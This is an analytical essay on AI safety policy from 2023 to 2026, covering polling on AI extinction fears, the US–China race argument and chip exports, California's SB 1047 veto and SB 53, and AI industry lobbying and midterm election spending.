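- A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity.

People readily agree with statements that pollsters present to them. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Android Central reported that the same survey showed most Americans think AI will one day destroy humanity. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, but probably few people would hold both after some thought.

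Prompting distorts the measured level of concern much more than the trend. If the wording inflates the answers by a similar amount each time, the measured rise and fall can still reflect real changes in concern.

YouGov's respondents are also volunteers from an opt-in panel. YouGov weights them by age, race, education and past vote to resemble the country, but people who choose to answer online surveys may still differ from everyone else, including in how they feel about technology. The published margin of error doesn't capture this. Quinnipiac, which telephones people at random, found even higher general concern, with 80 percent very or somewhat concerned about AI in March 2026, so the unease in YouGov's polls is not just a product of its opt-in panel. But Quinnipiac did not report a question on extinction, so it provides no similar check on YouGov's extinction series.

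Polls that campaigners pay for need even more caution, because the client can influence which questions are asked and which answers are publicised, even when the polling firm does honest work. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), another one-off survey, polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

### The claim that fear of losing control halved

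Campaigners have cited a much larger drop in the share of people concerned about losing control of AI, from 67 to 36 percent in two years. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public engaged in AI risk. If the figures were right, they would be the best evidence that the public lost interest before politicians did.

The reported fall from 67 percent probably isn't right. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single survey can't show a change over two years, so the 67 percent presumably comes from someone else's earlier survey. Nothing suggests that the two surveys asked the same question or covered the same countries. If they didn't, the figure could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

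Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, who both work at Seismic, have given a different account. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which they wrote with colleagues in November 2025, describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60 percent in various polls, and cites Seismic's survey as one of them. The survey's fieldwork had taken place five months earlier, and they would hardly have called concern steady if they had just seen it fall by half.

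They do acknowledge that the wider evidence is mixed, and that some polls suggest concern about AI's harms has declined. YouGov's series of polls on extinction would have supported a modest version of the claim, a fall of at most ten points, but most of that fall had reversed by the time they wrote.

### How much did voters care?

People can worry about an issue without voting on it. AI had low salience, meaning it mattered little to people compared with other issues.

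The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 and found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Most of the voters who ranked AI that highly therefore did not think extinction likely.

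The headline's "don't care" is a bit harsh. Respondents could choose only two issues, so a voter struggling to pay the rent may pick the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about AI. A person who tells a pollster that extinction is "likely" may not have a date in mind, or may think a member of Congress could do nothing about it. Still, it is odd to believe that a technology will probably end the human race and to rank it below two other issues. Some of the 27 percent, perhaps most, don't believe it in the way they believe that prices have gone up.

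Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people chose the most and least compelling of four messages. This forced them to make trade-offs, whereas an ordinary survey lets people say that everything is important. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

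Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons also pose a catastrophic risk, so the abstract, distant threat of extinction may have been less persuasive than large-scale harm in general.

The paper was meant to show that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, and its results fit that aim. Still, online searches point the same way. The paper found that Americans and others hardly ever searched for "AI extinction", even around the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

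### The data centre vote

Public concern about AI seemed to have changed completely by the November 2026 elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls. Reason headlined its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

Concern about AI almost certainly did not rise from 6 percent of voters to more than half in five months, because the two figures come from questions that measure different things. The Argument counted only voters' top two issues. In the exit polls, a voter could call data centres a major factor and still care more about something else, and CBS noted that data centres were not the most important issue.

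The phrase "AI data centers" also combines two subjects in one question. Voters afraid of superintelligent machines and voters angry about their electricity bills could both have named them as a major factor, and the result doesn't distinguish between these voters.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Opponents gave their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life at 15 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Quinnipiac had also found 65 percent opposed in March, but it let opponents choose from only three reasons (electricity costs, water use and noise), so nobody could say that they objected to AI itself.

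Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the most useful evidence, because it surveyed mostly the same people twice, in late winter and in summer. It recruits its panel by probability sampling rather than taking volunteers. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, a very large change for a survey of this kind. But the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent over the same period, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

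CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres in their communities. Dislike of AI probably made it easier to object to a data centre, even if it didn't start the opposition.

According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned partly on taking a hard line against data centres. But a governor can satisfy local opponents by blocking a data centre or protecting household electricity bills, without requiring anyone to test whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon.

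### Evidence from outside the United States

It is much harder to say whether concern fell in other countries, because there is little evidence from surveys that repeat the same questions. Seismic's survey of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland gives a single snapshot from June 2025. Across the five countries, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs.

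So AI was a low priority for the public outside the United States too, which gave other governments the same freedom to change course. Europeans may also have been less hostile than Americans to AI at work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which more than 60 percent of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and 84 percent wanted the technology managed carefully to protect privacy and keep workplace decisions transparent. The 84 percent figure looks like support for the AI Act's rules on employers, which the EU later postponed. It is not much of a guide to what Europeans thought about frontier models.

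### Who moved, the public or the politicians?

Public concern and political attention to AI risk both rose in 2023, when leaders took up catastrophic risk, but they later diverged. By May 2024 the Senate's AI roadmap had put innovation first, and in January 2025 Trump ended the federal reporting requirement. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in March 2026 it found that 74 percent did.

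Support for regulating AI extended to Trump's own party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 9 percent thought it had done too much. Among Democrats, 80 percent thought it had done too little.

Politicians were probably not responding to the dip in extinction fears, although it is the one piece of evidence that they were following the public, and it did overlap with the change in Congress. Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, a month after YouGov had found 43 percent concerned about extinction, so he was hardly reacting to a collapse in public fear. When fear recovered in the first half of 2025, the administration kept to the same approach, publishing its AI Action Plan that July and moving against state laws in December. If politicians had been watching this number, they would have reacted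 to the rise as well as to the fall. With so few people voting on AI, they had little reason to watch it.

Public support for more AI regulation is only limited evidence that policymakers defied the public, because "regulate AI more" can mean almost anything. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63 percent of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 54 percent about privacy, compared with 18 percent about extinction. Other dangers closer to the frontier safety agenda drew more concern than extinction, with 57 percent very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 44 percent about harmful weapons. But respondents could have been thinking of an insurance company's software or a military drone rather than frontier AI.

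People also lacked firm views on who should write the rules. When YouGov asked about the federal government blocking state AI laws, 40 percent opposed the idea, 31 percent supported it and 30 percent weren't sure. In Annenberg's winter survey, 52 percent wanted Washington to lead on regulating AI and only 15 percent wanted the states to, even though the states were by then writing most of the rules.

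A member of Congress who voted for a law against deepfakes and ignored frontier models could claim, with some justification, to be giving people what they wanted. Although the public never demanded the frontier safety agenda of 2023 in any detail, it also never asked politicians to abandon it.

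## How did rivalry with China become an argument against AI rules?

Politicians who opposed AI rules in 2025 often gave rivalry with China as their reason. In May, Ted Cruz said that to win the race, the United States had to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri, a law professor, quotes him in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a long attack on this reasoning.

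The reasoning behind Cruz's remark goes in four steps, and each depends on something that could be false.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI decides national power | The country with the best models gains a large military or economic advantage, and gains it quickly |
| America's lead over China is small | China is close behind, but the United States can keep its lead if it moves fast enough |
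| Safety rules slow the leader | The rules cost American developers enough time to matter, and Chinese developers don't lose as much to their own rules |
| So safety rules endanger security | The extra speed adds more security than accidents, misuse and theft take away |

The second step already has some tension in it. A small lead makes every week seem important, but it also suggests that leads in AI don't last, and a lead that doesn't last is less valuable.

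### Where the argument came from

Technology companies were using the race argument years before anyone in Congress proposed to license frontier models. American fears date from 2017, when China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI Now Institute found that opponents of a federal privacy law, and of a package of antitrust bills in 2022, also used the race argument.

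In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. It set limits on processing power and on how fast chips could exchange data (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation.

Some of the officials behind these controls were worried about advanced AI. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford. Buchanan had argued that computing power gave the United States an unusually durable advantage, because advanced chip production is concentrated and governments can control chip exports. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported CSET, the Georgetown research centre where several of these officials had worked.

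Biden's officials thought the United States could compete with China and still impose rules on American AI developers. A year after the chip controls, with Buchanan advising on AI, Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. That reporting requirement was the only binding federal duty that frontier developers have ever had.

Worry about advanced AI also strengthened the case for speed. After ChatGPT's release, key officials became concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer describes three ideas that spread in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who believes all three has equally strong reasons to want safe systems and to fear delay.

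In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for faster AI development. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its top priority rating for supplies under the Defense Production Act, the same law Biden had used for his reporting duty.

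Sam Altman was already using the comparison with the atomic bomb to seek funding in 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, he warned American intelligence officers that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way, and asked for billions of dollars in public funding for OpenAI. It is also an odd comparison for opponents of regulation to favour, because the original Manhattan Project was a secret military programme. AI researchers under those conditions would have had far less freedom than under any AI law Congress considered.

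### What DeepSeek changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Abiri gives its training cost as $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though he notes that developing it probably cost much more. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which are less powerful than the ones American companies could buy.

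A week later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 proved Trump right. He said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China obviously would not.

Trump had been promising to revoke Biden's AI executive order since December 2023, so DeepSeek's R1 can't have caused the revocation, but it gave his administration a vivid justification afterwards. Americans who had assumed that China was years behind could now download and try a Chinese model themselves.

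Sacks was wrong about China, though. Since 2023 Chinese regulators had required companies to pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public, a requirement American developers never faced. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed its assessment. China was hardly a model of frontier safety, since these rules mainly concern content and Beijing had dropped a stricter licensing requirement from an earlier draft.

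He also didn't explain how the order had hamstrung anyone. Nothing about R1 suggested that DeepSeek had caught up because government reporting requirements had slowed American engineers.

### How close is China, and what is it racing towards?

There is good evidence that the American lead is small. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Abiri also cites a general knowledge test on which the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in 2024. This may exaggerate the change, since a test can't distinguish between two models that both get nearly everything right. The British AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is also consistent with a small lead.

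Abiri concludes that the US lead over China in AI isn't worth sacrificing safety for, because it will vanish anyway. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. If those advantages couldn't produce a durable lead, he reasons, cutting safety rules is unlikely to.

A six-month lead may be valuable even if it never grows. For example, it could give defenders time to repair software before criminals get a model that can attack it, though that benefit depends on using the time for safety. The lead can also last indefinitely if the leader keeps advancing.

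There is less evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI first. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy, and Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not centralised the country's computing power, which it would probably have to do for a state AGI project. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, and even if the government isn't interested today, it could change its mind quickly if either company seemed about to succeed.

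Several of Trump's officials don't believe in the AGI race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology rather than Chinese. If the prize is market share instead of permanent dominance, losing a few weeks to safety tests is an ordinary business setback.

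### Do testing and transparency rules slow developers down?

Critics and defenders of AI rules have little direct evidence about how such rules affect innovation. Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, but he relies heavily on examples from other industries. Start-ups in a British financial regulator's testing programme got to market faster, and California's rules on zero-emission cars helped create Tesla. These examples are weak evidence about the effects of testing whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons.

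His evidence on AI is weak as well. IBM cut the time it took to clear data by more than half after adopting common standards for recording where data came from, but these were industry standards rather than a law. He also presents a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, although it was about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrency. He concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, as American banks found after the financial crisis.

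China's experience suggests that how a rule is designed matters more than whether it exists. Baidu waited about six months for approval, but once companies knew what paperwork to submit, most leading Chinese models won approval in weeks. Requiring government approval can cause serious delays, at least at first. American and European frontier rules mostly require companies to publish plans, run tests and report accidents, and a developer can do much of this while training continues.

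Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI on delayed and withheld model releases comes closer to measuring the effect of regulation. The rate was 4 percentage points higher in the EU than in the UK, which had no frontier AI law. European regulation may explain the gap, but that includes privacy and competition law as well as AI rules. The figures also concern where companies sell a model, which has little effect on how soon they can build the next one.

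If testing and reporting slowed an American developer by 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the developer would lose about 7 days of progress a year (0.02 × 365). A Chinese competitor that started five months behind and moved at the developer's old speed would need about 20 years to catch up. Rules like California's would have to slow developers many times more than that to decide the race, and nobody has shown that they do. A six-month pause, however, could use up the whole lead at once.

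### Does moving faster make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri describes a trap in which each country drops its safety rules for fear that the other will, and both end up more exposed. He expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks first, then biological weapons, and finally AGI that nobody can control. He argues that to address each danger, governments need the tools that deregulation removes, such as tests before release and liability for harm.

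His section on disinformation is mostly about social media platforms, so it has little bearing on frontier AI safety policy. The point about biological weapons is much stronger. If an American model helps a terrorist make a virus, the first victims may well be American, whether or not China tests its models. A country can therefore benefit from its own safety rules even if its rival has none.

If a Chinese spy steals the weights of the best American model, the United States loses its lead, however fast the developer was moving. Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government how they protected their weights. An administration mainly worried about losing to China had good reason to keep that requirement.

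Defenders of the race argument reply that a side that holds back gives away the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a halt in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In the most ambitious version of this reply, democracies have to build AGI first so that authoritarian governments can't use it to entrench surveillance and repression.

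Against a long unilateral pause, I find this hard to answer.

A government that stopped its own developers for a year would be trusting that its rival would also stop, or was too far behind for it to matter. But the argument from rivalry with China is much weaker against testing and disclosure rules, which don't require anyone to stop. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has without contradiction both called for tighter chip controls on China and supported California's SB 53.

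The race argument may also be self-fulfilling. Transformer reports that when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that its opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Restraint can be mutual, and the two governments agreed in 2026 to improve communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

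### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025, the same month he moved against state AI laws, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Companies use the H200 to train and run advanced models, though it is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The Commerce Department made the change official in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, eligible chips faced a 25 percent tariff, and an independent tester in the United States had to check them. The federal government required outside testing of chips bound for China while opposing state rules on the models that such chips can train.

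Trump's two positions are hard to reconcile. If a few months' lead over China is so valuable that American developers can't spare time for safety reports, it makes little sense to sell Chinese developers the hardware they lack. If the lead is secure enough that the sales are harmless, safety reports wouldn't threaten it either.

The administration defended the chip sales. Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This is a coherent policy for winning market share, but it fits poorly with the claim that national survival depends on staying ahead.

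Gupta and Reddie trace the problem to the Biden administration, when officials never defined exactly which dangerous uses of AI the chip controls were supposed to prevent. As a result, nobody had to show that the danger had passed before relaxing the controls. The debate turned into bargaining over business interests, and "security" was used to justify whatever limit was convenient.

Beijing did more than Washington to hold up the chips. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. This is a problem for Sacks's theory, since China was trying to replace American chips even when it could buy them.

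Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left the post the week before.

Washington was tightening its own policy by then. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally removed Biden's export control on the weights of advanced models, which the administration had already said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's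 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* in The Indian Express. He has an interest in saying so, but opponents of safety rules have not produced even this much evidence, since no Chinese executive has credited California's reporting requirements with helping his company catch up.

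## How did AI companies and investors try to change the agenda?

AI companies helped spread the argument about China. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Companies and their investors also lobbied officials, paid for campaigns against particular bills and, from August 2025, spent heavily on elections. It is hard to show that these efforts made governments retreat, and most of the retreat happened before companies and investors spent the biggest sums.

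### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's public position changed a great deal in two years.

| Date | Occasion | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary hearing | A federal agency should license the most capable models |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Opposed the bill; Washington should write the rules for frontier AI |
| March 2025 | Comments on Trump's AI Action Plan | Companies that work voluntarily with the federal government should get protection from state frontier laws |
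| May 2025 | Senate Commerce hearing | Requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead |

The AI Now Institute accuses Sam Altman of going in fifteen months from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision". OpenAI had a reasonable answer in 2024. Altman had asked for a federal agency, and a company can want one national regulator without wanting separate rules from California.

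In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval for AI would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had recommended licensing, which is a form of government approval, to another Senate committee. He may have changed his mind because Chinese models had improved a lot. But Trump had also returned to office, and OpenAI's written comments that March suggest that the company was tailoring its arguments to his administration. The comments mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every policy proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

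Abiri notes that Google also wrote to the White House that March, saying that the outcome of a "global AI competition" would depend on policy. Meta funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race in 2025. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

Critics who say the industry dropped its support for regulation after 2023 are mostly describing OpenAI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had not been enthusiastic about regulation before then, and had argued in an essay against AI safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. Meta's leaders had never signed the extinction statement. Anthropic went from having doubts about SB 1047 to supporting SB 53 a year later.

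### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, the same amount of computation as in Biden's order. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions that another company had spent $10 million or more developing or modifying. Developers would have had to:

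- take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- write and follow safety and security protocols
- be able to shut down the models they directly controlled
- hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours

The bill would also have created a state board for frontier models and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

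The bill was milder than Altman's licensing plan in that developers would not have needed permission to release a model. But it would have made them liable for some of the damage their models did, as Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Some companies may sincerely have preferred a licence, because they would at least have known when they had done enough, whereas under the bill a court might have decided what "reasonable care" meant only after a disaster.

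OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also criticised the bill, as did eight House Democrats in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047 even though he owned an AI company, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). A group of current and former employees of frontier AI companies also supported it. Their statement, which opens the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), warned of risks as severe as loss of control and human extinction. Anthropic held back its support until August, when its CEO, Dario Amodei,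 wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei's letter followed a round of amendments. The spring version of the bill, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a new state body to oversee frontier developers. In August Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had proposed. He gave up the new body but kept a board within an existing agency. He also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state, and prevented the attorney general from seeking penalties for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent danger. Anthropic generally favoured regulation, and this is one of the clearest examples of a company changing the text of a frontier safety bill.

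The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. After the amendments, it approved the final version by 30 to 9, and the Assembly did so by 48 to 16, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The opponents' campaign may have persuaded a few senators, since eight more voted no even though the bill was now weaker. The bill still passed easily, which left its opponents with only Newsom to persuade.

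### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

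Newsom's first objection is a reason to cover more models, which nobody in the industry wanted. The second makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but it applies poorly to catastrophic risk, because a model that can help design a virus can do so whether its developer sells it for medical research or for writing emails. The blogger thezvi argues in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that a state can't enforce limits on how people use a system once somebody has developed it unsafely.

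The third objection is the strongest because in 2024 there was little evidence about which safeguards worked, and the federal safety institute was still writing its guidance. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and developers, so his objection to size thresholds evidently wasn't decisive. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits, so he was probably more worried about those obligations.

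It is unclear whether AI companies influenced Governor Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047. In his veto message, he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he never mentioned China. But near the start, he said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor whose state depends on an industry has a reason to avoid hurting it even without being lobbied, and lobbying records can't measure that kind of influence.

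Wiener responded that AI companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. This was nearly true, since the companies' only federal obligation was a reporting requirement.

### From lobbying to election money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These are small sums in Washington, where Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all issues in 2024.

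The increases show that the companies were more active, but not what they achieved. Companies lobby more when legislators propose more bills that affect them. They must disclose which subjects they lobbied on but not which side they took, so spending by Anthropic in favour of a safety rule would look the same as spending by OpenAI against it.

The larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports replacing state AI rules with a single, light federal law. Its operators modeled it on Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friendly candidates and punishing hostile ones. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit arm that doesn't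 have to name its donors.

The group claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Citation Needed counted a total of $75.8 million across the group's three committees in July 2026. Pledges and money for the nonprofit may explain the difference. A watchdog alleges that the network broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

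Public First, the main rival, started a few months later. It has a similar structure, and much of its money also comes from the AI industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm by November 2026. Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition matters less than it appears to, because using Anthropic's money for other work leaves Public First with more to spend on campaigns.

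### What the money bought in 2026

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Race involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
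| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Official records of spending for or against particular candidates show lower figures. By 6 November, Gage counted $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from Public First and other groups that favoured tougher rules. Supporters of regulation spent more on both measures.

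Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran for a congressional seat in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future wanted him defeated, but it isn't clear that its money was responsible, since Public First spent almost twice as much on the other side. During the campaign, each side gave reporters a favorable poll, and the two polls disagreed about who was ahead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

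Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI employees were so angry about the race that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the committee's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Bores said the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but that total overstates the effect of its money because most of them ran in safe seats. Its candidates lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two other committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish candidates close to the industry, and all ten of their targets lost. But nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First backed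 candidates from both parties, and its Democrats generally won while its Republicans mostly lost. A candidate's party was a much better predictor of these results than which AI committee had helped.

Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

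### Did philanthropists buy influence first?

Critics of the AI industry object to its political spending, but their opponents complain that wealthy donors worried about catastrophic risk had bought influence in government by 2023 and had partly created the apparent consensus.

The complaint has some basis. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It helped pay for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies while Biden was president. It also supported the think tanks RAND and CSET, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million, according to Transformer, another of its grantees.

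Republicans and left-wing critics of the industry both dislike this network. In April 2025, Ted Cruz began investigating whether an AI nonprofit had misused taxpayers' money. AI Now argues that philanthropists' interest in human extinction ended up strengthening the government's ties to AI companies, because the voluntary testing that followed relied on the companies' help.

A congressional fellow can draft memos, explain what a compute threshold is and suggest hearing witnesses, which gives them real influence in an office where nobody else understands the subject. But the foundation's money can't explain on its own why attention rose in 2023 or why it fell afterwards, because the foundation was funding AI policy work before ChatGPT came out and continued after Washington lost interest. The donors also didn't get very much, since the main federal result was a reporting duty that lasted until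 Trump's first day back in office.

### Why spending doesn't prove influence

Corporate political spending rose as governments retreated from AI safety, but Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz didn't endorse him until July 2024. Donations from the super PAC Leading the Future can't have caused the Senate's innovation roadmap, the revocation of Biden's order or the Paris summit, because all three came before the group existed.

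Donors also tend to choose politicians who already agree with them. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). They have large crypto investments too, so their motive is hard to determine. Companies also adjust to politicians. OpenAI wrote its comments on China for an administration that had already announced its goal of "global AI dominance".

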